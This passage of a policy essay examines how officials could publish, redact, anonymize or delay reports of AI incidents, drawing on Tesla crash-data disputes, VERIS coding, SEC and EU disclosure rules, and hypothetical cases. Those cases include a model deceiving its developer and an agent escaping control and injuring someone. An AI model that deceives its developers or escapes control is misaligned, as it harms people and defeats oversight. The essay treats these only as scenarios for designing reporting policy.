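| Flaw exploited | Other attackers | When everyone with the same flaw has fixed it | Security teams at once, researchers later |
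| Repair status | Attackers, while the flaw is still open | On repair | Affected people and other users |
| Dangerous technical content | Attackers | Perhaps never | A few specialists |

Suppose the housing agency reports that on 4 May 2027 its software refused a man's application because it matched applicants to income records by name and year of birth alone. Nobody attacked the software, so the report describes no exploited flaw or other dangerous technical detail. The agency could publish the date, its own name, the product and the type of failure without helping anyone do harm.

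The man's name is the most sensitive item. Combined with his income and arrears, it could help a fraudster impersonate him for years. But the agency can leave it out, because he could recognize his own case from the other details.

Publishing the cause carries a small risk. A well-paid applicant who learned that the software mixes up people with the same name might try to pass as a poorer namesake. This stops working once the agency matches on full dates of birth.

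Details of some everyday systems are more useful to cheats. According to FOIA Advisor (2026), a blog about public-records cases, a federal judge ruled in October that the US tax agency could withhold the "data cards" its AI models use to decide which complex partnerships to audit. A partnership that read them might learn how to avoid an audit. If the housing software also screened for fraud, the agency using it would have a similar reason to withhold the screening rules, but not the fact that it had refused the wrong man.

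### The dangerous half page

The hospital attack is harder because the report has to describe a crime. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between safety reporting, which aims to protect people from an AI system, and security reporting, which aims to protect the system from attackers. Security reports need more information about the attacker and the method, which another attacker would also want.

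Even so, much of the engineer's six pages would not help a thief. The hospital's staff and patients already know the date of the attack, for example. Officials might still need to withhold the date the developer noticed the theft, to protect an intelligence operation.

Naming the company could attract other thieves while its security is still weak. Naming the model would tell criminals what to look for, and since the developer can't recall the stolen copy, that risk could last for years. But hospitals trying to defend themselves need to know which model the gang is using, and a gang that wants to sell the weights will presumably advertise them by name anyway. The case for naming the model is probably stronger.

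Employees have a better claim to anonymity than companies. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarizes a March ruling that let a US health agency withhold the names of 35 employees after people in the office received threats. The agency released the names of the director and deputy director. A published account of the hospital attack could similarly name the responsible executives and leave out the engineer.

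Describing the unguarded account requires more care. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer simple methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model. Saying that the thieves used an old account without two-factor authentication would therefore teach other attackers very little. The account's name, its login page and the route from there to the weights would be much more useful to them, at least until the developer closed that route.

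Security engineers already publish general information about weaknesses. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog assigns public numbers to known software flaws so that users can look them up. Pustozerova and colleagues list numbered flaws in AI agents, including ones in GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio. A forgotten account at one company wouldn't get a number, because it isn't a flaw in a product that others use. Still, the catalog shows that people can name a weakness without publishing instructions for exploiting it.

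If officials fill in the repair status only after a flaw is fixed, any thief can infer that a blank means the flaw is still open. To prevent this, officials would have to withhold the repair status from every report for the same fixed period, or withhold the whole entry until the flaw is fixed.

The most dangerous details would let a reader repeat the attack, such as the gang's software or the prompts that produced it. The patient's family doesn't need these details, but some researchers do. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined and could include reproducing incidents as well as documenting them. The researchers' needs conflict with security more directly than the family's, because a report detailed enough for a researcher to reproduce an attack would let a criminal do the same.

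In incidents involving AI agents, the dangerous details could fill much more than half a page, since Pustozerova and colleagues recommend collecting any available message histories, execution logs and records of connected systems. Investigators may need all of these, but a public account could explain in a few paragraphs what the agent did and which safeguard failed.

Fields that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. A thief who read the company's name, the type of flaw and a note that repairs are continuing would know where to go and what to try. Officials therefore need to read the public version as a whole before releasing it, and when in doubt they should wait, since they can't take back published text. This justifies withholding a few doubtful passages for a while, but not the type of failure or the fact that a patient died.

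SB 53 nevertheless exempts the whole report, although a developer could complete its four required items without describing how to get into the account. Federal law may soon do something similar through H.R. 9477, a bill that relies on Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. In an April 2026 case about export restrictions, summarized by FOIA Advisor, a judge repeated an earlier view that agencies don't have to release the harmless parts of a record properly withheld under that exemption. On this view, if the bill became law, the Department of Commerce could withhold the date of the hospital attack without considering whether releasing it would do any harm.

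### What developers and evaluators already publish

Developers' own publications are a rough guide to which details they consider safe. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI publicly identified itself, the victim, the type of failure and one of the models involved. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research added the number of agents and described how the agents had worked together. Anyone who thinks these details are too dangerous to publish from a government filing should explain why OpenAI could publish them itself.

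There are reasonable explanations. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and stopped the intruders before OpenAI came forward. A company may also publish what it considers safe in one case and have good reason to keep quiet in another. But the comparison weakens the argument for exempting every report in full.

Developers also publish system cards, long documents about new models that usually include results from tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. The cards tend to give scores and general descriptions of the tests, and to leave out the questions and the most harmful answers. A reader can learn that a model has become better at breaking into computers without learning how it does so.

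It is often harder to tell what a system card leaves out, because an author can omit a test without leaving a visible redaction. METR and Redwood handled this better by listing the subjects that OpenAI had asked them not to investigate. Readers can see that the report doesn't cover how well the company's safeguards worked, and can ask the company about them.

The FRONTIER Act would make this kind of marking compulsory for some documents. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require the independent organizations that assess the largest developers to describe any material limit on their access to information. The bill would also let a developer postpone publishing its transparency report on a model released under confidentiality for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary received the report by the release. Readers might not know that a postponed report existed.

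### Crash reports without the crash

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but still need a human to supervise them. Manufacturers must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed a tow. NHTSA publishes the reports, but manufacturers can ask it to withhold particular fields as confidential business information.

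Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that openly criticizes Tesla on this subject, found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that the company files about 85 percent of these reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Electrek accepts that the high number isn't necessarily a problem, because Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than anyone else's.

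Tesla withholds the crash narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, and in virtually all of them it also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one of Tesla's filings. The filing shows that a 2026 Model Y was going 69 miles per hour on a Las Vegas highway, in clear weather, when it and a passenger car collided. A notice that the text "may contain" confidential business information replaces the narrative. Readers can't tell which car hit the other, or whether anyone has checked that the text is confidential.

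The narrative, the version and the operating area would not help anyone cause a crash. They are similar to the "cause" and "model" fields in the table, which injured people and researchers need. Tesla's objection is commercial. According to The Drive, it argued in court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. They probably could, since crashes sorted by software version might show whether an update had made the cars safer, which buyers would also want to know.

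The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing data under the Freedom of Information Act, and in March 2026 a federal judge ruled partly for each side. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge let NHTSA withhold Tesla's narratives and version data under the exemption for confidential commercial information. The newspaper had argued that drivers can see individual items on their phones or touchscreens, but the judge didn't think this made the full collection public.

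NHTSA lost on other manufacturers' data because it could not prove the information was confidential just by showing that a company had asked for confidentiality and the agency had agreed. The agency also hadn't proved that releasing Tesla's operating-area data would do harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

The ruling shows that even without a special exemption, a company may be able to keep the most useful part of a report from the public. The judge considered how Tesla itself treats the information, not how the industry does, so it didn't help the newspaper that other manufacturers publish their narratives. NHTSA had also routinely granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, and the judge found that Tesla had reasonably relied on this. A company that redacts everything for years with the regulator's agreement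 therefore has a stronger legal claim to continue.

Other attempts to get around the redactions have had mixed results. In an earlier case, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), a requester argued that news stories and leaks had already revealed similar information about Tesla, and lost. An NHTSA spokesperson told Business Insider that Tesla had asked for the redactions and that the Vehicle Safety Act restricts what the agency can release.

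### What the missing fields hid

Electrek got further by using the fields Tesla left in. It compared the city, month, time, vehicle and speed in the federal data with local news, and by mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes whose press coverage hadn't mentioned driver assistance. In Clute, Texas, police had suspected a medical episode after a driver left the road and died. Tesla's filing gave a speed of 104 miles per hour and listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", which according to Electrek means Tesla had confirmed from the car's data that the system was engaged. In Moraine, Ohio, news reports about a motorcyclist's death hadn't identified the car as a Tesla.

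None of this proves that the software caused the crashes. A system can be on when the driver is speeding or another car is at fault, and a reader would look in the withheld narratives to tell those crashes from ones the software caused.

Tesla's experience with its Robotaxi service suggests that publishing those narratives might even help the company. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes how Tesla withheld every narrative for most of a year, then refiled its reports without the confidentiality marking. In six of the 17 crashes, Tesla's car was standing still when someone else hit it. Other operators of automated cars, including Waymo and Zoox, had been publishing detailed narratives all along.

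Other narratives were less flattering. In two, a remote operator took over a car that needed help and drove it into a metal fence or a construction barricade. These crashes matter for judging the service because the human backup is supposed to make it safer. Before the release, critics could count the 17 crashes but couldn't tell these two from the six in which the car was stationary.

The crash data suggest that if legislators required companies that train frontier models to publish incident reports and let them choose the redactions, some would publish nearly everything, and one, possibly the one with the most incidents, might withhold nearly everything. These companies may behave differently from car manufacturers, though.

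### Checks on what companies black out

New York and Illinois require developers to justify the redactions in their published safety documents, and the FRONTIER Act would too. A justification is useful only if it is specific enough for someone to check. A developer might write, for example, that naming a login page would help thieves until the company closes it next month. An official can't check a notice that a passage "may contain" business secrets, and a company can paste that notice into thousands of reports. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce set standards for these justifications but wouldn't require them.

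Another check is to give officials the unredacted text. This stops a company from using redactions to hide facts from its regulator and lets officials investigate, but it doesn't make the text public. For example, NHTSA could read Tesla's narratives all along while they were withheld from the public.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary unredacted copies of developers' publications. It is less clear about the annual audits, because one clause gives officials access to a redacted audit report while the general rule seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full one. The auditors would see everything, but developers could restrict their note-taking or forbid them to copy documents.

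Someone independent could also review the redactions. The courts did this for the crash data, but the ruling came more than four years after NHTSA issued its order. The judge also could not order the release of Tesla's narratives on the grounds that the public needed them, because the exemption for commercial information, unlike the one for privacy, doesn't involve weighing the public interest. For the exact crash locations, the judge thought drivers' privacy interest looked barely more than trivial, but asked for more information before weighing it against the public's interest.

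The FRONTIER Act's 30-day review of redactions in outside assessments would be much quicker than a lawsuit, but the Under Secretary would decide, and NHTSA's experience shows that a regulator can get into the habit of agreeing with companies. A reviewer outside the department could check a random sample of each developer's redactions every year and publish the share that were justified. That would expose a company that blacked out everything, even if no member of the public knew enough to complain about a particular passage.

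Expiry dates on confidentiality would deal with secrecy that outlasts its reason, but companies have little incentive to propose them. During an audit of its crash reporting, Tesla asked NHTSA in a letter to keep its confidential material secret "in perpetuity", and it repeated the request in a separate investigation in December 2025. Some of that material, such as vehicle identification numbers that could identify people, might deserve long protection, but a software version from 2025 seems unlikely to matter to competitors in 2045.

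A general rule could end each redaction after a year unless the company gave a fresh reason to renew it. In the hospital report, the company's name would probably become public after the first year, while the gang's prompts might stay secret for as long as they worked on anyone's model. Private people's names could stay redacted permanently.

Legislators would also have to change how long companies keep the redacted text. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require developers to keep the documents they publish for at least five years. The federal bill also requires them to keep full audit reports for five years after they stop deploying a model. If the same five-year minimum applied to incident reports, a developer could delete the redacted paragraphs of the 2027 hospital report in 2032, before some of them were safe to publish.

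## What survives anonymization, aggregation and delay?

Expiry dates on redactions would open a report gradually, but the frontier AI laws keep the whole report closed and have officials send politicians a yearly summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information. California's provision, as published on Counsel Stack, doesn't define either word or set a minimum number of incidents, so officials will have to decide how much to remove. There are so few developers that officials may have to remove nearly everything to keep them from being identified.

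### Five developers and three incidents

Suppose a law covers five developers, called Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. The yearly summary lists three critical safety incidents at three different developers, without naming the developers. Newspapers have already reported a fatal attack that used weights stolen from Alder, and an agent that escaped Birch's control and injured someone. The third incident therefore happened at Cedar, Dogwood or Elm.

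The summary also says that this incident involved a model deceiving its developer, and that the model's weights were public. Only Dogwood publishes its weights, so anyone who follows the industry can identify it even though officials have removed every name.

This reasoning depends on the summary counting both incidents the newspapers reported. It might not, since California officials decided that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below their threshold. The reader can therefore make a very good guess but can't prove it, though a journalist would probably still contact Dogwood.

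The words "at three different developers" ruled out Alder and Birch as the source of the unexplained incident. Without them, only the remark about public weights would have narrowed the list. But readers would no longer know whether one company was behind all three incidents, which is one of the more useful things a summary could tell them.

A few facts are enough to identify a company in such a small industry. Two yes-or-no facts, such as whether the weights were public and whether the model was in internal use only, can't distinguish all five companies because they create at most four groups, but three well-chosen facts can. Singling out one of the 8,846 reports that NASA's aviation system received in February 2026 would take at least 14 yes-or-no facts.

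Readers can also compare the summary with other documents, such as the revised safety frameworks that the laws require large developers to publish. If the summary said that an incident in March involved weak access controls, and only one company rewrote its access rules in April, readers would have reason to suspect that company.

Companies might help narrow the list of suspects. Until someone notices the remark about public weights, Cedar and Elm are wrongly under suspicion, and each has a reason to deny involvement. If both do, only Dogwood is left. Dogwood can't safely issue its own denial, because the state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

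Competitors can learn more than the public, since each knows what it filed. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how a rival can exploit this even when officials publish only totals, by submitting carefully designed reports and comparing them with the published figures. For example, if officials hide any count below five, a rival could send four invented reports of stolen weights. If the table then shows five thefts, one is real, and if the figure is hidden, there were none. Californian officials "may" review reports from the public, so this method would work there only if they reviewed the false reports and believed them.

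To keep Dogwood anonymous, officials would have to leave out the fact that the model's weights were public. But people who have downloaded the model need that fact to recognize that the warning applies to them. They most need to know that the model deceived its developer, because Dogwood can't update their copies.

The forgotten account in the hospital case is easier to anonymize, because any of the five companies might have one. So anonymization preserves lessons about ordinary security failures fairly well. It is worse at preserving lessons about how a particular model behaves, which is the part of frontier AI that officials understand least.

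### Counts too small to print

If a published health table shows one person in a small town with a rare disease, the neighbors may know who it is. The usual precaution is small-cell suppression, which means hiding any count below a set number. The agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't let researchers publish counts of one to ten patients.

With a threshold of five, the summary of the incidents at Alder, Birch and Dogwood would look like this.

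| Type of incident | Actual number | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, with death or injury | 1 | Hidden |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | Hidden |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | 1 | Hidden |
| Model deceiving its developer | 1 | Hidden |
| Total | 3 | Hidden |

Legislators would receive an empty table. If officials printed only the zero, which identifies nobody, and the total, a reader could fill in the rest. The three hidden numbers, none of them zero, must add up to three, so each is one. Statisticians who hide one number therefore often have to hide others that would reveal it.

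Waiting for more incidents doesn't help much. At three a year, the total would pass the threshold of five after two years, but all four types would reach it only after at least 20 incidents. That would take about seven years even if the incidents were spread evenly across the types.

Officials could decide that suppression makes no sense here and publish the total. A yearly count of three would show that companies are using the reporting channel and that officials are handling a few cases, not hundreds. If the count were zero in a year when newspapers had reported a death, legislators would know that either the incident fell outside the definition or a company hadn't filed.

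The count would leave out most of what people want to know:

- **Causes.** A forgotten account and a bribed employee each add one to the total.
- **Repeat failures.** Three failures at Alder look the same as one each at Alder, Birch and Dogwood.
- **Who was harmed.** The count doesn't distinguish a dead hospital patient from a deception that hurt nobody.
- **How hard companies looked.** A company that searches all its logs will probably report more incidents than one that searches none.
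- **Overlap between states.** The hospital death would appear in the Californian, New York and Illinois totals, so if each state counted three incidents, there could have been anywhere from three to seven.

Even the trend is hard to read. If independent incidents happened at a steady average of three a year, chance would produce five or more in nearly one year in five, and one or none in about as many. A legislator who saw the count rise from one to five might reasonably conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

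Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between analyzing one incident to reconstruct its technical and organizational causes and analyzing many incidents together to find patterns. With enough comparable reports, researchers could check whether models that lack a certain safeguard are involved in incidents unusually often. Both kinds of analysis need a record of each incident, so researchers can't do either with only a total count.

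### Coding an incident

Officials could publish a short form for each incident, with answers chosen from fixed lists. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that, for privacy reasons, standardized reports use categories instead of narrative text, with each category broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. Their example is the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which the telecoms company Verizon uses to code security incidents for its annual report on data breaches.

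VERIS describes an incident along four axes: who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how they affected it, for example by compromising its confidentiality. Each axis has its own list of permitted values, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology*. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) explains that the Australian state's standard for reporting information security incidents includes parts of VERIS.

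The file that defines the format, *vcdb-merged.json*, shows how the engineer's six pages would be recorded. The year of the theft is required, but the month and day are optional. The developer would be reduced to an industry code, a country and a range for its number of employees. The method might be "Use of stolen creds" or "Exploit misconfig", and the result "Exfiltrate", meaning the thieves took something out. Other fields record how long the company took to notice the theft and to contain it. A separate field can mark an event as a near miss, which has no equivalent in the state AI laws.

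A security team could learn from this that thieves had got in through a badly managed account and that nobody had noticed for, say, three weeks. It wouldn't learn that the account belonged to a former contractor, that a manager had refused to pay for closing it, or in what order the thieves had acted. Verizon listed recording the order of steps as a feature under consideration for a future version 2.0.

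The scheme also has no obvious place for a model that deceives its developer. A person coding Dogwood's incident would have to force it into one of seven main categories of action, which include hacking, misuse and error. Someone could add a category, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that frequent changes make data hard to compare across years. If nobody revises the list, more and more cases end up under "other".

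Pustozerova and colleagues call the choice of categories a deliberate trade-off, because broad categories hide useful differences and narrow ones produce combinations so rare that they identify someone. With only five developers, the compulsory fields in VERIS can be enough to identify one. Suppose Alder and Birch each have more than 100,000 employees, Cedar and Dogwood have a few thousand, and Elm has 400. Elm would be the only company in the band from 101 to 1,000, so any entry in that band would identify it. VERIS also allows the coarser labels "Small" and "Large", but Elm would be the only small company.

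Incident data can still be useful after it is anonymized and aggregated. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents, collected from almost a hundred contributors. Because the data is anonymized, a company can contribute without expecting to be named. The summary lists 1,492 healthcare incidents and estimates that attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20 percent of breaches in that sector, by phishing in 14 percent and by abusing login details in 11 percent. A hospital's head of IT could use these figures to decide what to fix first.

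Verizon mostly analyzes industries at the broadest level of the official classification, where code 51, information, groups software publishers with newspapers, film studios and phone companies. Such broad groups work for a sector with thousands of incidents, but a state AI office may have only three. When an earlier edition had only 25 breaches in construction, Verizon's *Introduction to industries* warned of relatively low confidence in any statistic drawn from them.

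In differential privacy, another technique, officials add small random errors to published figures so that readers can't tell whether any one record is in the data. An error of two would barely change Verizon's count of 1,492 healthcare incidents, but it could turn three critical safety incidents into one or five.

Verizon also keeps the underlying records private. Contributors were told to leave out anything that might identify an organization or a person, according to Verizon's *DBIR Report 2023* (2023), and agreements with partners and customers limit what raw data Verizon can share. The format's notes allow victims' names only in a separate public database of incidents already disclosed. So anyone who wants to check a particular case has to rely on voluntary disclosure and the press.

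If AI offices collected near misses and smaller incidents from every company that uses AI agents, they might have enough records for a scheme like this to work. The housing applicant's case could then be one of several hundred with the same code for "confused two people with the same name", and the total might persuade a software company to fix the fault. The narrow legal definition of a critical safety incident keeps the number of records small, which makes it hard to publish anything about the incidents.

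### Deadlines for software flaws

Officials can delay an account and still eventually publish it in full, but some people will have needed it earlier. How much harm the delay does depends mostly on who controls it and whether it ends automatically.

People who find flaws in other companies' software have the most practice at delaying publication. They usually tell the maker privately and set a date on which they will publish, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team generally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker normally gets only seven days.

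A delay that lasts until everyone has fixed the problem might never end. Verizon reports that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws it tracked in 2025, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. A model's own misbehavior may have no complete fix. Project Zero's deadline still works in those cases because it doesn't depend on a fix.

In July 2025, Project Zero also started a trial. About a week after telling a maker about a flaw, it announces the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires. It keeps the technical details private until that date. Anonymized summaries instead hide the name and keep some of the details. The hospital's security staff might find the name more useful, because they could ask the developer what was going on.

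This practice relies on an outsider who knows about the flaw and is free to publish it. An incident at a frontier developer may be known only inside the company, so an official would have to take the outsider's role.

### When the Attorney General can postpone an announcement

The SEC's rule on cyberattacks requires disclosure within four business days. It allows a delay only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The law firm WSGR noted that people expected such delays to be rare.

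Under Department of Justice guidelines (2023), the first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add up to 30 more if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, a final delay of up to 60 days is available, but only for national security. Any delay beyond the 120-day total needs an order from the SEC.

The company has to request a delay through the FBI. A request for an extension should arrive at least five business days before the current delay ends. If the Attorney General refuses the extension or doesn't answer, the company has to publish within four business days after the delay ends. The Justice Department can also end a delay early if the risk has passed.

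The department asks whether disclosing an attack would be dangerous, which is a much narrower question than whether the attack itself was. It thinks companies can usually describe an attack in general terms without creating a serious risk, and that prompt disclosure often benefits public safety and national security. It lists a few situations that might justify a delay, such as an attack that used a technique with no well-known defense, or a government operation against the attackers that publicity would spoil.

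In the hospital case, the unguarded account wouldn't qualify for a delay on the first ground, because companies know how to secure accounts, but a jailbreak that works on every company's models might. An imminent police seizure of the gang's servers could also justify a delay of a few weeks. The department can limit a delay to part of the information, so a company might have to announce the date of an attack but not yet its nature.

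If the developer is listed on a stock exchange and decides on 1 March 2027 that the theft is material, the SEC's rule would require it to disclose the theft by 5 March. If the Attorney General granted every ordinary delay, up to the 120-day limit, the announcement would come in early July. California's less informative summary would first count the incident about half a year after that, in early 2028, without naming the company.

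If no official acts, the SEC's rule makes the information public, while the state AI laws keep the report closed because their exemptions have no expiry date. This difference may matter more than the length of any particular delay, because busy offices often fail to act.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's stages

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report to officials, through a single platform, severe security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting (summarized in Mondaq, 2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notice.

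Unlike California's law, the act has reporting stages, which let a company say little at first but require it to add more later. The act covers products with digital elements, so it may not apply to a model that customers use only over the internet.

The act also requires the national cybersecurity team that receives a report to pass it on without delay to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available. The team can hold the report back on justified cybersecurity grounds, for instance while the manufacturer and others are still coordinating a fix, but only for as long as strictly necessary. It must tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, why it is waiting and when it expects to share the report. In particularly exceptional cases, even ENISA gets only general information at first.

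The national team decides on the delay, sometimes at the manufacturer's request, and the delay is supposed to end when the security reason does. There is no fixed limit like the SEC's 120 days. But somebody else in government knows that the report exists and can ask about it, whereas a Californian official who decides not to share a report doesn't have to tell anyone.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. If they don't do so in time, the authorities may. The full reports generally stay with officials, so this resembles the middle position of confidential reports and public warnings. It is too early to tell whether the warnings are useful.

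### Four ways to publish the hospital attack

Officials could combine these tools into several kinds of publication. The table compares four of them, using the dates from the hospital case and assuming the fixed period is one year.

| Format | Speed | Detail | Exposure of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly count | Early 2028 | One incident in a total, if officials don't hide the total | Very low on its own; higher if readers can combine it with other facts |
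| De-identified narrative | Weeks, if an office writes it promptly | Cause and remedy, without facts that only fit one developer | Readers may guess from a short list |
| Named entry after a fixed period | March 2028 | Nearly everything except dangerous technical content | Certain, but after repairs |
| Immediate named entry | Within days | Whatever the company knows so far | Certain, while the company may still be vulnerable |

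The yearly count is the worst option because it would tell readers almost nothing and would appear only about two months before a named entry that told them almost everything. Its one advantage is that it hardly exposes the company, which could matter if companies would otherwise hide incidents. But a named entry after a year would also spare them the initial headlines.

An immediate entry informs readers soonest, but the first account of an incident is often wrong or incomplete, as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was, so companies would need a duty to update it. It is also the format most likely to help thieves find their next target, though officials could reduce that risk by naming the company and the type of harm first and holding back details of the flaw.

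For other developers, a prompt, de-identified narrative is the best of the four, because it gives them the cause and the remedy within weeks. It would work like aviation's open bulletins, though with much weaker anonymity. An office that publishes one should warn companies that readers may guess which company was involved, because a broken promise of anonymity could make the next company less frank.

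Narratives could also identify each developer by a permanent code, so that readers could see whether "Developer 3" kept having the same problem, which a count would not show. But if one incident became public under the company's real name, readers could match it to the code and find the company's other incidents.

Officials could combine formats, for example by issuing a warning without names in March 2027 and adding a named entry a year later. Readers would then connect the two, so the warning would be anonymous only until the entry appeared. The company would need to know this when it filed. A manager might still prefer the delay to an immediate named entry, because a year later the company could say what it had fixed.

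The length of the fixed period matters most to the patient's family. California generally gives people two years to sue over a wrongful death, although courts sometimes start counting later when relatives couldn't have known who was responsible. If officials waited three years to name the developer, the family might learn whom to sue only after the deadline had passed. If officials waited 18 months, the family would have at most about six months to find a lawyer and file.
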